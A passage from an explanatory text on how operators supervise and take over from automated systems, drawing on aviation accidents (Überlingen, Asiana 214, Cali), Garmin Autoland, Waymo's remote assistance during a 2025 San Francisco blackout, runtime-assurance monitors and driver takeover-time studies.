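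TCAS can reverse an advisory when one crew does the opposite. Among other conditions, at least nine seconds must have passed since the first advisory, at least four must remain, and the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Designers included these limits because crews would lose trust in a system that kept reversing its advisories. According to the BFU, the conditions for a reversal were not met at Überlingen. The 100-foot condition seems poorly suited to two aircraft descending together, since the danger is that their altitudes are similar.

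The BFU saw no real contradiction between the two instructions, because a resolution advisory takes priority over a controller. That priority was clear from the purpose of TCAS as a last resort, but not from the documents the crews used. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. International rules left the choice of action to the pilot's judgement. Under Russia's published right-of-way rule, a pilot who saw another aircraft on his left at the same level was supposed to descend. The BFU considered right-of-way rules irrelevant to this accident, but this one would have done little to help the crew see that descending was wrong.

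Training did not settle the question either. The Tupolev pilots had never practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator. The Boeing pilots had, but their scenarios did not include a controller who contradicted an advisory. Such conflicts had already occurred. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), a safety bulletin by the collision-avoidance manager at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, opens with an earlier case. Law was still preparing the bulletin when the aircraft collided.

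The BFU named the descent against the advisory and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes, and the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations as a systemic cause. The systemic cause matters more for designing a rule. The TCAS logic worked as intended, but it depended on both crews obeying it, and nobody had made sure they would do so if a controller contradicted it.

### An unnoticed mode: Asiana 214

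On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco too high. A trainee captain was flying, supervised by a pilot on his first flight as an instructor. The aircraft had an autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically and in some modes holds the airspeed the pilot has chosen. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) describes the mode changes step by step.

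The trainee wanted to lose height, so he selected a mode called flight level change. He seems to have forgotten that he had just entered 3,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned landing. Since the aircraft was below 3,000 feet, the system began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. This mode leaves the thrust levers where they are and, despite its name, does not hold the airspeed.

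| Situation | Autothrottle mode | What controls the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Speed | Autothrottle |
| Trainee selects flight level change | Thrust | Autopilot, by tilting the nose |
| He disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers to idle | HOLD | The pilots alone |
| Both flight directors off at once (did not happen) | Speed | Autothrottle |

The last row refers to the flight directors, which display guidance for the pilots to follow. On visual approaches, Asiana crews had an informal practice of switching both flight directors off, then switching the instructor's or monitoring pilot's back on. On Flight 214, the two were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and held 137 knots, according to NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The crew did not know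 the autothrottle was in a different mode, so the practice would have helped them only by accident. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of investigation slides, adds that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the practice.

At 500 feet, the airspeed was exactly right, but it was falling because the engines were at idle. The trainee believed the autothrottle would keep the airspeed from falling too low. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed and the trainee took at least 24, according to a conference talk by NTSB investigator William Bramble, reported in AeroSafety World. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots, too late to climb away. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

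The 777 also had a function that engaged the autothrottle if the speed fell too low. At this flap setting, it would normally have done so at 124 knots, but it did not work when the autothrottle was in HOLD mode. The trainee did not know about this exception, although a ground instructor had warned his class about it. FlightGlobal reported that an FAA test pilot who flew the similar 787 told investigators he had not understood the feature either.

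Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have maintained the speed after the trainee moved the levers, and KQED reported that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Boeing replied that the crew had numerous visual and tactile cues, according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014). Both companies' arguments are fair. The airspeed indicator was correct throughout, and a pilot must watch it when landing. But a pilot who believes the autothrottle is holding the speed will look at the indicator less often, particularly when busy with the descent. The NTSB named the crew's errors as the main cause and the system's complexity and poor documentation as contributing factors.

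### Why people lose track of modes

Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes a system is in one mode but it is in another. The operator then gives an instruction that has a different effect in the actual mode, or waits for the system to do something it will not do. The cruise control driver from the beginning, whose system had gone into standby, made the second kind of error, as did the crew of Flight 214.

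Nadine Sarter and David Woods did the classic research, studying pilots of highly automated airliners. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) explains why modes had become harder to follow. On simple devices, the mode changes only when the operator changes it. On a modern flight deck, it can also change because the aircraft reaches an altitude, a protection function intervenes, or the other pilot presses a button. A pilot can therefore lose track of the mode without touching anything. The resulting error is often a failure to act, which is difficult to catch because a colleague sees no wrong action.

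In an earlier simulator study, Sarter and Woods gave 20 airline pilots tasks that tested their understanding of the Boeing 737-300's automation. Most of the difficulties came from not knowing which mode was active and not fully understanding how the functions worked together. Both problems were present on Flight 214, where nobody noticed HOLD and the trainee would have misunderstood it if he had.

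In a very similar accident at Bangalore in 1990, an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 sank short of the runway with its engines at idle. It was in a descent mode that controlled speed by raising or lowering the nose instead of changing thrust. One pilot switched off his flight director, but the other's stayed on, so the automatic thrust did not return to speed mode. Publishing the lesson evidently did not prevent a similar accident 23 years later on another manufacturer's aircraft.

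Experience helps pilots understand an autoflight system, but it takes time to gain. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60 per cent of the pilots did not feel fully comfortable with their autoflight system until they had flown it in service for about three months. The pilots estimated that they had learned 42 per cent of what they knew about it in service. Feeling comfortable is a weak test of understanding, because a pilot may not encounter a rare exception in those months. The trainee on Flight 214 had flown the 777 in service for only 33.5 hours.

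### Remedies and the evidence for them

Comparing sensors is the obvious remedy for a false input. According to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, the redesigned MCAS uses two angle-of-attack sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5°. With only two sensors, the system can detect a disagreement but not determine which one is right, so it has to switch itself off. Switching off is acceptable for MCAS because, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out, pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

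A function that must keep working needs at least three sensors, so that two can outvote a faulty one. Voting can still fail if the sensors share a weakness. In 2008, water froze in two of the three angle-of-attack sensors of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan, France, and jammed them at similar values. The computers rejected the one working sensor, the stall protection did not work, and all seven people on board died.

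Boeing also changed MCAS so that, after activating once, it cannot activate again until the angle of attack has returned to normal. Boeing's *737 Updates* states that MCAS never overrides the pilots' ability to control the aircraft. These changes would limit the harm even if both sensors gave the same false reading, so they are arguably a better safeguard than the second sensor.

The evidence for mode displays is less encouraging. The 777 marks a new mode on the instrument panel for ten seconds, and all three pilots on Flight 214 missed the change to HOLD. In a simulator experiment, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots. The pilots looked at basic values such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode display, and often missed automatic mode changes. A small word on a panel evidently does not attract enough attention. A sound or a change in the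 main speed display might work better, if designers do not add one for every minor mode change.

Airlines also ask pilots to announce each mode they select. The NTSB (2014) recommended that Asiana reinforce this practice, because the trainee had not announced that he selected flight level change and the instructor was busy with the flaps. An announcement might well have led the instructor to question the selection. Announcements would have helped less with HOLD, because nobody selected that mode deliberately and pilots cannot announce a change they have not noticed.

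Designers can reduce the number of modes, or at least the number of exceptions. The NTSB called for a simpler autoflight system as well as better training. It reasoned persuasively that pilots have less to remember if low-speed protection works in every mode. But it inferred this benefit from an accident rather than measuring it, and removing a mode can also remove something pilots need. HOLD, for instance, lets a pilot set the thrust by hand without resistance from the motors.

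A warning triggered by the result, such as low airspeed, can help when the operator hasn't noticed which mode the automation is in. Flight 214 had a low-speed warning designed for cruise flight, where pilots have thousands of feet to recover. It sounded when the aircraft was flying at 120 knots, close to the ground, with its engines at idle. The NTSB asked for an alert that accounts for speed, height and the time the engines need to respond, so that it would sound earlier on an approach.

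The remedy for conflicting instructions is to decide in advance which one takes priority. After the Überlingen collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to state that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller. A later version of TCAS added the ability to reverse an advisory when both aircraft descend close together. Airbus introduced an autopilot mode that flies the advisory by itself. This avoids delay and argument in the cockpit but makes a false advisory harder to stop.

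### The operator's tasks in this layer

The operator has to know which rule is active, so she should check the display every time she selects a mode and after she moves a control that the automation was using, as the trainee did with the thrust levers. If the display is unclear, the aircraft's behaviour may show whether a rule is active. For example, if the speed falls to the chosen value and keeps falling, nothing is holding it there.

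The operator must also check that the rule's conditions actually hold. On a 737, she can compare the captain's instruments with the first officer's, and a stall is unlikely if pitch attitude, thrust setting and speed all look normal. The time available for this check varies widely. A driver cannot check a radar target in 1.25 seconds, so she has to take precautions beforehand, by cleaning the sensor and leaving a longer gap in the rain. The BFU warned crews not to check at all after a TCAS resolution advisory. At night and at high altitude, pilots cannot judge another aircraft's height and path by eye, so any delay just leaves less time for the manoeuvre.

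A pilot needs to know in advance whether a collision-avoidance advisory or a controller's instruction has priority. The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds between the advisory and the collision, but a pilot has to start the manoeuvre within five seconds of an advisory. Training should therefore include conflicts in which a simulated controller confidently gives the wrong instruction.

Finally, the operator has to know how to stop the function and what state the system will be in afterwards. A driver can release the emergency brake by pressing the accelerator, and the car can immediately move again. On the 737 MAX, the cut-out switches stopped the stabiliser motor but left the stabiliser where MCAS had put it. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They apparently restored the electric power to move it, and MCAS pushed the nose down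 again. The crew needed to trim the aircraft back before they cut the power, but this was hard to work out in a few seconds with the stall warning shaking the controls.

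## Goal-based functions, which choose their own steps

Unlike an emergency brake, a goal-based function works out its steps during operation, so no manual can list them in advance. The operator supervises whatever plan the software produces.

### From an objective to a plan

An ambulance route planner shows how such a function works. Its objective is to reach an address, and its constraints exclude some routes, such as those under bridges too low for the vehicle. Its model of the world contains everything it treats as true, including the map and the expected speed on each road. In the simplest search method, the planner extends partial routes from the starting point, always continuing the quickest one so far, and stops when the quickest route reaches the address. If new information during the journey differs from the model, for example because a road has closed, the planner searches again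 from the ambulance's current position.

"Cheapest" refers to a cost function, a formula that turns each route into one number. Suppose this planner uses

cost = minutes + *w* × risk

where the risk is a score for each route and *w* is a weight that somebody has to choose.

| Route | Minutes | Risk | Cost at *w* = 2 | Cost at *w* = 3 | Cost at *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | 26 | 29 | 32 |
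| B | 26 | 1 | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The planner chooses route A at *w* = 2 and route B at *w* = 4. The weight *w* is the maximum number of extra minutes the planner accepts to avoid one point of risk. Route B takes six minutes longer than route A and avoids two points, so the choice changes at *w* = 3.

With the planner, a dispatcher decides once, in a settings menu, how much weight to give speed against safety, instead of choosing between the fast road and the safe one on every trip. She makes this decision before she knows which roads it will affect. If the manufacturer set the weight, she may never make the decision.

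The choice can also change during a journey. At *w* = 4 the ambulance sets off on route B, but if a queue then adds three minutes, B's total rises to 33 and the planner switches to A, the riskier road, if the ambulance can still reach it. The switch follows the formula, but it would surprise a dispatcher who thought a high weight meant "use the safe road". To rule out the riskier road, she needs a constraint, such as no route with a risk above 2. The planner will then never use A, even if B is blocked and the ambulance has no other way through.

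A wrong model is harder to notice. If ice has raised B's risk to 2 and nobody has updated the map, the planner still shows B's cost at *w* = 4 as 30, when it is really 34, more than A's.

### Flight management

Airliners have used planners for decades. The crew enter the route, the aircraft's weight and the cost index (the cost of time divided by the cost of fuel) into the flight management system, which works out the best speeds and the point at which to start descending. It passes its targets to the autopilot and autothrottle, which hold them.

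The cost index does the same job as *w*. An index of 30 kg per minute means arriving a minute earlier is worth 30 kg of fuel. If flying faster saves four minutes and burns an extra 100 kg, the time saved is worth 120 kg and the system chooses the higher speed. At an index of 20, the same four minutes are worth only 80 kg, so the system chooses the lower speed. Airlines usually set the index, so the pilots supervise a plan whose main trade-off the airline has made.

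A flight management system can also accurately carry out the wrong goal. On 20 December 1995, the crew of American Airlines Flight 965 were approaching Cali, Colombia, at night, in a hurry after accepting a more direct approach. To fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, they entered its identifier, R. The first entry listed was a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. They accepted it without checking its location, and the aircraft turned left towards it, into a mountain valley. The crew noticed the turn and tried to come back, but the aircraft hit a ridge, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The map display had shown the turn, so a glance at the new route before accepting it could have revealed the mistake.

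### An emergency landing in Colorado

Garmin's Emergency Autoland, a system for light aircraft, takes over far more of the flight. It chooses an airport, flies there, talks to air traffic control by synthetic voice and lands. It is goal-based once a rule has started it, which happens when somebody presses a red button, or when the system detects a loss of cabin pressure or concludes that the pilot is incapacitated.

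According to Garmin, the first complete use of its Autoland system in an emergency was on 20 December 2025. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes the flight. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The system engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and landed there safely. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the system had been activated.

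On the way, the aircraft broadcast a message that wrongly reported "pilot incapacitation". The operating company's chief executive said that both pilots were conscious and deliberately left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They monitored it and were ready to take over. Flying's *Garmin Autoland passes first real world test* mentions some initial confusion. The account of the pilots' reasoning comes from their employer, but it fits what the aircraft did.

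The false message mattered because controllers who think nobody on board can respond will clear the airspace and expect no help from the crew. Whoever designed it seems to have treated activation as evidence of incapacitation, although the system also activates for other reasons.

The chief executive also gave the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function" as a reason for leaving it on. The pilots could switch it off and fly the whole approach by hand, or leave it on and accept its choices. They might have wanted something in between, such as keeping the automatic descent and landing while handling the radio themselves. One landing shows that the system can work in a real emergency, but it is weak evidence of how often it would, even with more than 1,700 equipped aircraft in service.

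### Delegating part of a plan

Designers of drone control systems have tried to offer that middle ground. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman compared it to a sports team's playbook. When a coach calls a play, the players know roughly what to do, and the coach can add details or leave them to the team. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, illustrated below with examples for a team of survey drones.

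| The supervisor gives | Example | The machine has to |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Have pictures of the bridge by noon | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Follow the river, then photograph the bridge | Follow the plan, whatever the result, or report that it can't |
| Something to avoid | Stay out of the eastern valley | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| Something to include | Recharge at the northern station | Include it, or report that it can't |
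| A policy | Losing a drone is worse than arriving late | Weigh its options accordingly |

The first and last rows differ in how far ahead the supervisor has to think. A goal describes one result she wants now, while a policy ranks many possible results, including some she has not foreseen. This makes a policy useful for long missions but hard to write well. The weight in the ambulance planner is a very small example of a policy.

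Miller's main example is a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. A mission leader selects "airfield denial", which means preventing an enemy from using an airfield. The software already defines this mission as flying in, attacking and flying out, perhaps with an attack on air defences first. The leader must specify the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She can then let the software plan the rest, or go on to choose the formation, the altitudes and the individual aircraft. A complete plan could take as few as five selections. If the target was beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reported that no plan would work.

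That prototype was for planning on the ground, and Miller's systems were only partly complete. Aircraft of the kind he had in mind are now flying. The US Air Force wants its Collaborative Combat Aircraft to accompany crewed fighters, and the first two designs, from General Atomics and Anduril, began flying in August and October 2025. In a December 2025 test with the Australian air force, Boeing's MQ-28, working with a crewed fighter and a command aircraft, destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. These flights do not show how many such aircraft a pilot could direct while flying her own.

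Experiments tested a simpler playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which participants had up to eight robots on their team. They could call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or both. When the opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defence, the playbook increased the success rate and shortened the games. People did best when they could use both methods, though their workload was slightly higher. The flexible interfaces outperformed the restricted ones with four robots but not with eight, probably because choosing how to delegate takes time, and players with eight robots had none to spare.

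### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate this number with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. If a search drone can work alone for 240 seconds and each interaction takes 40 seconds, the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is (240 + 40) ÷ 40 = 7. While the operator deals with one drone, the other six are searching.

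The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the drones need her one after another. If all seven need her at once, the last waits 6 × 40 = 240 seconds. Smaller overlaps also reduce the fan-out. If each drone waits an average of 20 seconds before she reaches it, and the wait counts as part of the interaction, each interaction takes 60 seconds and the fan-out falls to 300 ÷ 60 = 5. It also falls to 5 if she instead needs 20 seconds to remember what each drone was doing.

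An operator working at the full fan-out has no free time, so nobody is considering whether the search is still in the right area. How much it matters that a vehicle has to wait for the operator depends on what it does meanwhile. A drone wastes some battery if it circles, but it cannot wait if it is flying towards another aircraft.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

The same arithmetic applies to driverless taxis, though their remote staff do less than a drone operator. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote assistance agents answer specific requests from the car's software, which can reject their advice. They do not continuously monitor or drive the cars. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. The fleet drove more than four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides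 each week.

If all 3,000 cars were in service and a request took 30 seconds to answer, a car would have to drive for at least 21 minutes between requests. It is not publicly known whether it does. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies it covers refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

On 20 December 2025, the day of the Autoland flight, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

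Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the first signals failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside assistance.

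In an invented example, each car normally needs help after every 21 minutes of driving, but dark traffic signals reduce this to every ten. An agent with 43 cars, spending 30 seconds on each, takes 21.5 minutes to help them all once. Each car therefore drives for ten minutes, gets half a minute of help and waits for 11 minutes. A service that copes easily at noon can thus fail by evening without any car driving worse. Sharing requests among all the agents helps when one agent happens to get several at once, but it cannot help much when hundreds of cars have the same problem at the same time.

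Waymo's filing and the city's account differ on how bad this was. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as vehicles. Waymo said that not all the stops involved dark signals and that the cars resumed driving by themselves after more than 96 per cent of the stops. That percentage does not show how long the stops lasted, and at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The city counted 63 cars that people had to retrieve. It also reported that an ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes and that cars were in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the head of the city's emergency department described 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for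 first responders, including one in which the caller waited 53 minutes on hold.

It is usually safe for a single car to stop when in doubt, but many cars doing so at once can block a street. Fortune (2025) reported that some robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions, and an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some were blocking others. Clearing them might require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if software and agents treat each car separately.

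Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as having a blackout. The second change seems better. In the example, doubling the number of agents would remove nearly all the waiting, but a company cannot do that within minutes. Marking the region lets one person correct the model for every car, so that many agents don't have to answer the same question hundreds of times.

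### A wrong answer from a person

Remote assistance can also fail when the agent responds promptly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for it, then sent a remote agent a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

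NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, had already opened an investigation in October 2025 after a similar incident and thought it very likely that there had been others. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November, after a software update meant to resolve the issue. In December, Waymo announced a recall to update 3,067 vehicles.

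The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account in March 2026. The car had already stopped, which was the safe and legal response. The agent then supplied one fact for the car's model, without choosing a goal or judging a plan, and that fact removed the reason for stopping. A better design might require more evidence, such as a second agent's agreement, for an answer that lets the car proceed than for one that keeps it waiting.

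All seven companies told Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin incident is evidence that at least one company's system does not always do so. The senator's report also raises the possibility that connection delay gave the agent outdated information. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, much shorter than the time the bus was stopped. Delay matters more at Tesla because its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, and any delay then affects the steering.

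Remote assistance cannot help in emergencies that develop within a second or two, because the car has no time to send a question and must respond on its own. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, for example, lists a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the road away from a junction.

### When one network does everything

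Engineers have traditionally built driving software as a chain of modules. One module detects objects, the next predicts how they will move, a planner chooses a path, and a controller steers along it. An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with one neural network that turns camera images into a path or steering commands. Engineers train the whole network together on recordings of driving, so that its output comes closer to what good drivers did. Tesla moved the city driving of its driver assistance system to such a network in 2024, and the British company Wayve also develops end-to-end models.

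An end-to-end network can respond to anything in the image, whereas a chain of modules loses information at each step. If the first module outputs only "pedestrian, 12 m ahead", the planner cannot take into account that the pedestrian is looking at her phone.

People cannot check an end-to-end network one layer at a time. Suppose a car with separate modules drives past a school bus whose stop arm is out. An engineer can check whether the arm is in the list of detected objects. If it is missing, perception failed. If it is there, the fault lies in a rule or in the planner's weights. With an end-to-end network, she has the images and the path but no list of objects that the path must depend on. The manufacturer can train the network to display the objects it detects or to produce an explanation in words, which may help. But a correct display does not prove that the network used the stop arm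 when it produced the path.

The weight *w* disappears too. If the drivers in the recordings tended to roll slowly through stop signs, the car may do the same, and engineers have no setting that would give full stops more weight. They have to change the recordings or the training and then test the whole network again, since the change may have affected something else.

The person in charge of the car can no longer check its inputs, rules and plan separately, and can only judge whether its behaviour looks acceptable. Bainbridge described this position in 1983, and end-to-end models put engineers in it too. These models also make remote help harder to design. A person could answer the question about the school bus because Waymo's software had isolated one uncertain fact and could use the reply. A network that goes straight from images to a path has no obvious place for such an answer unless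 its designers build one in. Many systems combine learned networks with separate modules, so the difficulty varies.

### Cummings's argument

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, offers a general account of which work to give to machines. She adds a fourth kind of behaviour, expertise, to Rasmussen's skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour. People gain expertise by using their knowledge in very different conditions, so a pilot who has dealt with many failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same hours without any. As tasks move from skill to expertise, uncertainty usually increases, and people's advantage over machines increases with it.

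She argued that machines do skill-based tasks best, provided that their sensors are reliable. An autopilot holds a heading better than a pilot, who tires and takes about half a second to react. She considered rule-based tasks possible candidates for automation. She included route planning among these because the planner follows set rules, although it is goal-based in the classification used here. She warned that planners are brittle because they consider only the variables that designers thought of and could quantify. She considered knowledge-based reasoning and expertise beyond computers "for now".

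She argued that people should work with automation. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines in 2009, the captain chose to land on the Hudson River, and the aircraft's computers helped hold the right speed and pitch. In an experiment by Cummings and colleagues, one person supervised several robots searching an area, and letting that person coach the automation improved the results by up to 50 per cent. She was still making the argument in a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018).

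Some of her examples are out of date. She thought that computer vision lagged far behind human sight, and cited a program that recognised cats with 15.8 per cent accuracy. Driverless taxis now cover millions of miles a week in city traffic. She also cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who had computers of their own. Chess programs now play so well that human advice rarely helps them. This fits her theory, because chess has little uncertainty, and the human contribution should disappear first in such tasks. Machine reasoning in general has also advanced so much since 2014 that her "for now" is no longer a guide to what computers can do.

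Her point about brittleness has held up better. Waymo's cars had a rule for dark signals that worked thousands of times, but the combination of many dark signals, a limited number of agents and a waiting rule suited to smaller outages caused trouble. Similarly, Autoland landed the aircraft but broadcast a false explanation of the emergency, apparently because its designers had not allowed for a conscious crew who chose to leave it on.

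The recent cases give less support to the idea that people should handle whatever is uncertain. In Austin, the software was uncertain, and the person who resolved the uncertainty was wrong. Cummings might fairly reply that an agent who receives one yes-or-no question has little chance to use expertise, but that changes the advice. The person who receives the uncertain cases also needs enough time and context to do better than the machine, and somebody should measure whether she does.

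### A separate check

Engineers can check a planner's output even if nobody can inspect its reasoning. In a design called runtime assurance, a complex planner proposes each action and a much simpler program, the monitor, compares it with a few fixed limits. If the action stays within them, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise a simple backup controller takes over, for example by braking. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system monitors a human pilot and takes over in much the same way.

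A monitor for a car could compare the distance to an obstacle with the car's stopping distance, which is 25 m at 20 m/s on a dry road. If the planner outputs a plan to hold that speed until the car is 22 m from a stationary lorry, the monitor rejects the plan and brakes earlier. The check doesn't depend on how the planner chose the plan, so it works equally well if the planner is a neural network. The monitor is a rule-based function that constrains a goal-based one, and an engineer can test its rule thoroughly because the rule is short.

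A monitor that uses the planner's own list of objects will miss whatever the planner missed, so it needs at least partly separate sensors or software. It also protects only against dangers that someone can express as a rule, such as "Never pass an extended stop arm." A monitor enforcing that rule could have overruled the agent in Austin, but it would have needed a more reliable way to detect the signals than the car had, because the car had sent its question when its software had low confidence about them.

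The backup action has to be safe as well. Braking is a reasonable response to a single doubtful plan, but on the evening of the power cut, stationary cars were the problem. A monitor that covers only one vehicle cannot detect this, so somebody has to monitor the whole fleet. Waymo's new alert for rising numbers of requests provides part of that monitoring.

### What the operator has to do

The operator's work begins with setting the goal and its limits, before the machine moves. She should put anything that must never happen into a constraint and use weights only for things she is willing to trade off. She can test each weight on two or three familiar cases. The ambulance dispatcher, for instance, could check which road to the hospital the planner chooses on an icy morning.

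She then has to judge the plan, which is easier if the display shows the rejected alternative and how the two differ. From "Route A, two points better than B", she can see that the choice was close and that a small error in the risk scores would reverse it. When the plan is too complicated to check fully, she can still check its end point, as the crew at Cali could have done by looking at where the new route led. With a driverless taxi, nobody reviews the plan before each turn, so the company has to judge the taxi's planning in testing and by studying recorded trips.

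While the plan runs, the operator has to notice when the goal no longer fits. She cannot rely on the machine to notice, because it measures success by the goal she gave it. As San Francisco's traffic lights failed, giving people rides remained a sensible goal for some hours. By evening the city was advising residents to stay at home, and keeping the streets clear mattered more. The advice came from officials and the news, so an operator who watches only her own displays may learn of it late.

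Finally, the operator has to decide when to withdraw the machine's authority, and how much of it. The King Air's pilots could have taken over at any time but judged this more dangerous than continuing. Switching off Waymo's fleet would have left hundreds of cars in the road, so the company told them to park and brought them back to its depots in waves. An operator should therefore work out in advance what the machine will do once she withdraws its authority, who will do the work instead, and how long the change will take. If a fleet needs an hour to leave the streets, she has to decide an hour before the streets must be clear.

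## Monitoring and taking over in practice

To take back a function, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then do it. The vehicle keeps moving during all four stages. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 90 metres in three seconds.

### The time needed and the time available

Suppose a car is steering itself at 30 m/s and issues a takeover request when a stationary lorry is 210 m ahead. The driver then has 210 ÷ 30 = 7 seconds before the car reaches the lorry. Researchers call this the time budget. With hard braking on a dry road, the car needs 56 m to stop, so she must start braking within 5.1 seconds. On a wet road it needs 90 m, which leaves her 4 seconds. The times in the table are illustrative.

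| Stage | What the driver does | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears the tone and looks up from her phone | 0.8 s | 24 m |
| Understanding | Finds the lorry and realises it is not moving | 1.2 s | 36 m |
| Deciding | Checks the mirror and rules out changing lanes | 0.8 s | 24 m |
| Acting | Moves her foot to the brake and presses it | 0.7 s | 21 m |

She starts braking 105 m from the lorry and stops in time on either road. If she takes 2.4 seconds to understand the situation, perhaps because she first looks for a fault on the dashboard, she has only 69 m left to brake. That is still enough on the dry road, but on the wet road she hits the lorry at 52 km/h.

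The stages can also overlap, and a driver may grab the wheel before she understands what is happening. Most experiments measure takeover time up to the moment she first brakes or steers, so they would record this as a fast takeover.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) summarises Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies. That review found a mean takeover time of 2.96 seconds and a mean time budget of 6.37 seconds, a margin that appears comfortable. The table shows the four most common time budgets and the distance that would remain at 30 m/s.

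| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s | 56 m |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s | 59 m |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s | 99 m |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s | 119 m |

With a time budget of 3 seconds, a driver with the mean takeover time has just enough room to stop on a dry road, and a slower driver hits the obstacle unless she steers around it. Doubling the budget to 6 seconds adds only about 1.5 seconds for the manoeuvre. Drivers seem to use part of any extra time before they act, although the studies also differed in other ways.

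Without time pressure, people can take much longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when prompted, after either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. A car at that speed travels about 800 m in the longest of those times. Drivers who had been reading were slower on average, and their times varied more. These results matter for planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway, where a designer can choose how early to warn the driver. The researchers advised designers to consider the whole range of times, not just the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The results don't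 mean that anyone needs 25 seconds in an emergency, because these drivers had no reason to hurry.

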